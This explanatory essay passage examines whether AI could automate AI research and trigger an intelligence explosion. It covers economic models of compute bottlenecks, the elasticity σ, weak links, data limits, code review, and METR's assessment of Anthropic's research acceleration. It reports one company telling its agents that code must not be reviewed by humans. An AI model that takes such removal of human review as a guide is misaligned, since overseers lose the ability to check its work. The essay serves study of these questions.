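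Their doubts were mostly about shortages. Computing power came up in eleven of the interviews and data in five. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, because machines can already produce many ideas.

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", so some may keep quiet about their views.

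The numbers don't come from a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had written about self-improvement, and those who accepted may have found the subject more important than those who did not. The interviews also took place a year ago, before AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading companies.

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues shows how far the idea has spread. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration in which AI makes years of progress in months or less, not infinite growth. They expect AI research to become much more automated over the next few years and think people should take the possibility of full automation seriously.

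The paper is more cautious about the explosion itself, which it considers possible and consistent with evidence that it describes as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Citing work by Cunningham and colleagues, it also says that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion. The paper is evidence that prominent researchers, including some at the companies trying to automate AI research, regard the models by Eth, Davidson and Korinek as a reason for governments to prepare. It is not an independent check on those models, because all three are among its authors.

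The paper recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. This information would help to settle the value of r. Outsiders currently have to guess at the division, so they cannot tell how much of the recent progress came from research effort and how much from additional computers.

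## The case that the limit would only move

Besides thinking, research requires experiments, computing power, data and somebody to check the work. Most calculations of an intelligence explosion treat thinking as the only scarce input. If machines made thinking plentiful, one of the other inputs could become the new bottleneck. Progress might still be far faster than today, but it would then depend on the supply of chips, laboratories or reviewers.

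### Experiments take time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made an early version of this argument in 2008 in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders custom-made proteins from laboratories by email, and has a working nanodevice a few days later. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

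His reason is that knowledge of the world comes largely from experiments, and many experiments cannot go faster than the processes they study. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, so research on ageing takes months or years however clever the researcher is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run quickly, but somebody still has to check it against real cells, which takes time.

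Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, so his argument is more against instant progress than fast progress. He probably underestimates how much can be learned by thinking about existing data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from a public archive of shapes that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years. AlphaFold then made many further experiments unnecessary, but it could not have done so without the earlier ones.

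The argument applies to some fields much more than others. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, while a new drug has to go through years of trials. AI research falls in between. Its experiments are computations, so how many can be run depends mostly on compute. Companies can buy more compute, but that takes time. The dispute about AI is therefore mostly about whether machine thinking can make up for a shortage of compute.

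### How σ sets a ceiling

A standard formula combines compute, C, and thinking, T, into research effort, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two:

R = [½ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · T^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The two halves give the inputs equal weight. Suppose compute and thinking both start at 1, which makes R equal 1, and then thinking rises to 100 while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and R = 1/(½ + ½ × 0.01), or about 2, so nearly all of the additional thinking is wasted. If σ is 2, the inner exponent is ½ and R = (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × T, which gives 10.

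| σ | Effort with 100 times the thinking | With 10,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that if AI research is similar, an explosion that relied on software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

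Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He found that economists' usual range of estimates for σ would cap the speed of AI progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's. He thinks a cap below 10 is implausible, because researchers with unlimited thinking could do things like optimise every piece of software they use, and would gain far more from it than a washing-machine factory would. He also objects that economists estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes perhaps twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold.

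The ceiling also depends on the starting point. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, imagined a world with as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical one. People there could use the same formula to argue, wrongly, that billions of superintelligences would barely speed up Bob's work, even though his world has plenty of compute and hardly any thinking.

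The weights in the formula reflect that difference. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when thinking has half the weight, 10 when it has nine-tenths, and 1.1 when it has one-tenth. If a laboratory minimizes its costs, the weights at the start match its shares of spending, which is another reason to want the figures that Chan and colleagues ask companies to report.

### What AI companies' spending suggests about σ

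Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They first worked out what an explosion would require if machines could do everything human researchers do while the stock of compute stayed fixed:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β, so the earlier condition, r above 1, still holds.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times the weight on thinking has to be larger than β. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2, and the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall short.
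- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method estimates σ from how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs will double its compute per researcher if σ is 1, quadruple it if σ is 2, and raise it by only about 40% if σ is 0.5.

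Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, pay from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year. The news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

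They then estimated σ in two ways. The first treats raw compute as the input. Compute per researcher rose more than its falling price would explain if σ were 1, and the resulting estimate is 2.58. At that value, thinking could easily replace compute, and a fixed stock of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion.

The second treats the input as near-frontier experiments, test runs close in size to the largest models. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute needed for a full training run. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though each calculation got cheaper. This gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional thinking achieves nothing without additional experiments.

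Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on staff. Whether this means that compute and researchers can substitute for each other depends on what happened to prices. If compute was getting cheaper, companies were substituting it for more expensive staff. If experiments were getting more expensive, companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that more staff could not have replaced the experiments.

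Neither estimate is very reliable, and the second is less reliable than the first. For the second, research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and there is little evidence of how companies respond when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. For the first, companies may have bought more compute because they learned that larger models work better, or because investors gave them the money, and the method would count this as a response to prices. Most of the alternative calculations give a σ between about 1.5 and 2.8, but one that computes prices differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, though it is below 1 rather than above it.

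They conclude that it is not obvious which version is right. The first has better data, but if it described AI research correctly, accounting for training compute should not have changed its result. They therefore think an explosion based on software alone depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

### Smaller experiments and better ones

Davidson thinks more efficient software would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If software needs half the compute to reach a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that ability. A sceptic can answer that more efficient software also moves the frontier by making the largest models more capable, so the number of experiments the laboratory can run near the frontier stays the same.

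Davidson has a better argument from history. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If such experiments were the bottleneck, AI software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This makes a σ near zero hard to believe, but it does not show that σ is above 1, because the number of researchers also grew greatly and may have partly made up for the scarcer experiments.

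Readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) had a similar argument in the comments. One noted that AI researchers now use over ten million times as much compute as they did around 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet appeared, so the field has already worked with very different mixes of compute and people. Another replied that experiments had grown too, and that more compute would probably have stopped helping if everyone had kept their experiments to AlexNet's size or smaller.

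Machines could also choose experiments better. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that when compute is scarce, it makes sense to run no copies of a machine researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human's, because the human's ideas would already use up the compute. That seems a little too strict, since a machine with ordinary ideas could still find errors in the code before a run starts, or stop a failing run early. But the argument does explain why one machine with better judgement could be far more useful than a million with average judgement.

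Economists' estimates of σ do not capture this because they reflect changes in the number of workers, not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, smarter machines could get more from the same chips than this formula allows.

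Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He expects the difference between those two values to matter little until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold looks too high, because by the same formula a 10,000-fold increase already gives 15 times the effort if σ is 0.83 and 100 times if σ is 1.

Even under a hard ceiling on effort, progress could speed up for a while. Suppose automated research shortens the next doubling of software efficiency from 4.5 months to 4.5 days, and effort then stays at its ceiling. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Six doublings would take a little over nine months and make the software 64 times as efficient, compared with only two doublings in that time at today's pace. The seventh would take more than nine months, about twice as long as a doubling takes now.

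After that, the pace of progress would depend on compute. Once thinking is plentiful, research effort rises in proportion to compute, so the steady growth rate of software would be r times that of compute. This may already be roughly true. Erdil and Barnett observe that, among several software fields, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. They admit that this alone cannot show how far researchers could replace compute.

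Eth and Davidson similarly expect fixed compute and long training times to slow progress, but think plausible workarounds may still allow an explosion. In his later note, Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. He is not confidently predicting an explosion, and he says it is hard to know whether he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome.

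### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to the tasks that make up research, as in the model by Aghion and his co-authors. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a common step in scientific computing. Computers do this extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

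Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the American economy around this idea. They find that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. But faster improvement is of limited use on a fixed set of tasks, and most of the gain came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

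The model applies the same process to research, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth therefore speeds up for at least fifty years, but slowly. If AI continues past patterns of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but even then only when machines take over the last weak links.

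The historical part of this rests on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industries had automated in each year. The forecasts also depend on how quickly automation spreads, and critics mostly dispute that speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) compares the fastest growth that Jones considers for 2040, 13% a year, with its own forecast of at least 30%. Its forecast is higher mainly because Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over tasks sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the gap between economists and AI companies to weak links. Both sides can accept the model and still disagree by decades about when machines will take over the last human task.

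Erdil and Barnett expect those last tasks to remain for a long time in research. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, but for only one of the five most important. The other four involve things like preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. A machine able to do all of this could also do most other jobs, so they expect companies to automate much of the wider economy before fully automating research.

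They also think people exaggerate how much research matters for growth. American labour productivity grew 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they estimate that formal research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that. Much of the rest came from additional equipment, better management and learning on the job. If so, automated research would relieve only one of the limits on growth. Charles Jones attributes far more of past growth to research, but he counts as research many improvements that don't appear in research budgets.

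The example of the medical scientist fits science in general better than it fits AI, because AI researchers work almost entirely at a computer and never prepare tissue samples. AI companies have automated much of their own programming, while shop assistants and nurses still do most of their work by hand. Planning and judgement may take longer to automate than programming, but they do not require a laboratory either.

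### Too many agents and too few good tasks

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that AI models will become central to their own development, but that companies will lose more and more of the gain to friction as they add agents.

Some of the friction arises because agents do well when given a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without making others worse. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance.

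Running many agents in parallel also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents a day, and a few people can use 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, adding parallel workers can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast. He also expects office politics to slow progress slightly, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

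Lambert expects agents to run into the same difficulty if they think of the tasks themselves, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Trammell (2026) makes this point more precise in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In the usual equation, doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same factor, 2^λ, however large the effort already is. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

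The tools for dividing up research and putting the results back together would also have to improve. If they improve at least as fast as the quantity of research effort grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve more slowly, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

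Copies of an AI researcher can share code and experimental records without years of training, which could allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers work together productively. But copies also make similar mistakes, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He does not claim that any of this would necessarily delay an explosion, since hardly anyone has studied it. He suggests testing it by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and finding the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work.

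Lambert's forecast of linear progress is harder to test because he doesn't say what he would measure. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* shows why the choice of measure matters. People who expect diminishing returns point out that raising a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and then from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times as much compute at each step. Optimists cite Amodei's estimate that companies make training about four times as efficient every year. Together, these figures imply that efficiency gains alone would allow one such step about every 20 months. Models would then add nines of reliability at a steady, linear rate while efficiency grew exponentially.

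### Data that nobody has recorded

AI systems learn from data, and some of the data they would need does not exist yet. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that research depends on skills people learn only through experience, such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and making the chips. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. He thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt at training would fail. He thinks delays like these could stretch an intelligence explosion by several years.

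Some experts are already hard to hire. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments in which AI models learn to resist attacks. Designing the tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says there are "only so many" of them to hire. He warns that a company that tries to go too fast will just produce slop.

Davidson replies that machines can generate much of their own data. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a model can produce many attempts and train on those that pass. He also expects machines to become able to learn from much less data, because people can. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed many orders of magnitude more practice. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson trusts the market to overcome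 shortages.

This reply is convincing for code but less so for deciding which line of research deserves a year's work, because nobody can check that decision quickly. A model can practise a million programming problems in the time it takes to learn whether one research programme succeeded. Better learning methods would help, since models would learn more from each example, but somebody would still have to find those methods with the systems available at the time. Even Reed, though, describes a delay of several years, not a permanent limit.

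### Checking the machines' work

Human review is the bottleneck that companies can measure best today. Programmers usually submit their changes as "pull requests", which somebody else approves before they become part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

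The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People did more reviewing than before, but the company coped mainly by handing reviews over to software. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, and the share of pull requests on which they wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

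The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes, which is mildly encouraging for automated review. But as He and his co-authors say, these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain, and those problems might take years to appear. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on how much AI its developers could use. When He and his co-authors compared developers with others at the company in the same months, they attributed only a 1.46-fold increase to AI and the rest of the doubling to changes across the whole company.

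More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Using all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. It raised the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

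They explain this as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with additional effort, much of it human. The pattern fits a σ of 0.25 at each stage, well below the manufacturing estimate. If the two inputs have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26% if the effort at that stage stayed the same. The model leaves out that developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which Demirer and his co-authors call a significant simplification. Counting releases also treats a major new product and a small update as equal, so 30% could understate the gain.

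They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen in all four since mid-2025, though by very different amounts, but the total use that new apps get in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, a problem that faster programming would not solve.

Some companies have stopped treating human review as necessary. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that people stay accountable at every step. Removing people would certainly remove the queue. Its safety would depend on how many mistakes the machine reviewers catch in machine-written code, and copies of one model may well overlook the same things. A company could measure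 this by having people carefully recheck a random sample of the code the machines approved.

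## How far AI already speeds up AI research, and whether the effect feeds itself

Counts of merged code and new apps measure how much programmers produce, but not whether AI improves faster when it helps with the research. For a long time, outsiders could only guess at this, because the leading companies do most of the research and publish little about its progress. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in 2026.

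### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what Anthropic shared. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

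The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

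The result depends a good deal on models the public has never used. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold in its system card for Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

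METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute presumably kept contributing to progress, but it was already growing before October 2025, so its continued growth can't explain why the pace changed. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers that number very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

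Other causes, possibly including better training methods, probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An invention like that can speed up progress whether humans or AI develop it, so acceleration alone is not evidence of automated research.

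METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no significant sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is directly relevant to the argument that scarce experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot judge it.

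### How far to trust the estimate

Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the conclusions relied on it. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

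Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public also has an interest in which numbers people see. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

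METR does not appear to have simply adopted the company's view. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its researchers had not expected a large acceleration, and their conclusion goes further than Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in that report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer detected further gains in ability.

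METR reviewed that report separately and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the news site KSL. The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought the company had already crossed it.

METR cautions that the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which developers can train models on intensively. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding what to study, could be slower. The index may also understate progress, since METR saw signs that its growth sometimes lags behind growth in real-world effects. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version of the index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on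 advanced mathematics. If so, Anthropic's version would be a better guide to the skills that AI research uses most, but a worse guide to AI progress in general.

The other caveat is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. If the normal pace was 25% above the measured one, the 1.9-fold speed-up shrinks to about 1.5-fold. That would still be a large change for a single year. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up in 2026.

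### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls in October, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Todd cites even earlier self-reports of about two times for Claude Opus 4.6 and four times for the first version of Mythos.

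If the figures are taken at face value, a 12-fold rise in productivity produced a 1.9-fold rise in the pace of progress, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.26 (12^0.26 ≈ 1.9). If that were λ in the idea production function, doubling research effort would speed up progress by only 20%, far less than the 68 to 100% that the usual values of λ imply. An exponent that low would be strong evidence that most of the additional work is wasted or held up by something else.

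The polls are too weak to support that conclusion. METR calls them very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individuals' gains are not the same as the company's. An employee who finishes her own work 12 times as fast may spend the saved time waiting for a training run or for a colleague to approve her code.

The two figures also describe different periods. The 12-fold estimate is for October 2026, while the 1.9-fold one covers the whole year since October 2025, and staff had weaker models for much of that year. If the average gain over the year was fourfold, the exponent would be 0.46. Research also takes time to affect a model's scores, so work done in October 2026 could hardly have contributed to them. The polls compare work with AI to work without it, but the benchmark trend compares 2026 with a period when Anthropic's staff already used AI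 to some extent.

The comparison also leaves out β, the rate at which progress gets harder. If λ and β are both 1, and software would normally have doubled in efficiency every 4.5 months, then a year at 1.9 times that pace would make software about five times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. The next improvement would take about five times the effort, so keeping up 1.9 times the normal pace would require nearly ten times the research effort needed without the acceleration. That is close to 12, but the agreement probably means little, since benchmark scores do not measure efficiency and the true β is unknown. The example does show how a large gain in productivity can be consistent with a much smaller gain in speed.

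### What trials of programmers found

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, in which sixteen experienced programmers worked on software projects they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

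AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure has little bearing on the present, but the gap between what people believed and what was measured may still matter. In May, METR (2026) cited its earlier research when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which drew on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also criticised the small sample and the framing and coarseness of the questions.

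In METR's second trial, in late 2025, programmers chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. AI tools had improved enough that some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without them. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 (METR, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and would tend to underestimate its effect. METR redesigned the experiment, but this kind of measurement will get harder as fewer people are willing to work without AI, even for a few hours.

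Researchers therefore rely more on surveys and indirect estimates. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the increase was that large. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made engineering work about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and later 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic.

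Estimates vary partly because people mean different things by a speed-up. METR distinguishes gains on the tasks people did before AI, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to make one chart a week by hand and now makes 30, because each takes a minute. She makes charts much faster, but she wouldn't have bothered to make most of them by hand, so her work as a whole may be worth only slightly more. She could honestly report a 12-fold gain, a 1.2-fold gain, or almost anything in between.

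Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, every standard economic model Kwa considered implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. For example, if code has one third of the weight in producing research and other work has two thirds, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 8^⅓ = 2 times the output.

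The assumption about quality is the obvious weak point, and other people at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling. METR's *Notes* also summarise a test in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated checks. On the forum LessWrong, where Kwa posted the same argument, one commenter reported being able to test more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. Another considered what would happen if code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions. A researcher who spent half her time coding could then at most double her output of code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that code can partly replace other kinds of work, perhaps because people run quick experiments instead of thinking longer, or that much of the new code adds little.

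### What the companies count

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates each kind of work in the company's AI research from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which the company calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though no area had reached AL5. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

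Two measurements six months apart are weak evidence of the shape of a curve, and the remaining tasks are presumably the ones that were harder to automate. Both are reasons for caution about a forecast by Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, that on this trend Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures how work is divided rather than how fast it goes, so if a machine takes over a task that people already did quickly, the index rises but research speeds up very little.

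OpenAI measures its progress against two goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached the first, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. The news site Help Net Security added that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The second goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had reached the first goal, so its announcement is weaker evidence than METR's report, although the two companies describe a rather similar division of work.

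Neither description shows whether machines could manage a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers from them. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected the results of both projects. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

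Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may prefer work that resembles their own. The agents also used older models than those in METR's newest data. Even so, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Staff described "signs of life" suggesting that this might soon change.

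Agents do better when somebody specifies the task exactly. In April 2026, METR reported early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents rebuilt existing programs, including one with 16,000 lines of code. Some of these tasks would take a person weeks. An agent copying a program can keep comparing its version with the original. Open-ended research has no equally clear check, which may be why the agents in Kirgis's study could do weeks of engineering and still produce research that experts rejected.

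### Whether the loop sustains itself

A speed-up of this kind need not become an intelligence explosion, because each round of improvement may add less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests for this by multiplying elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. In the simplest version, the loop has two links:

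- When AI becomes 1% better, research effort rises by ε% (epsilon).
- When research effort is permanently 1% higher, AI eventually becomes r% better, where r is the returns to research effort.

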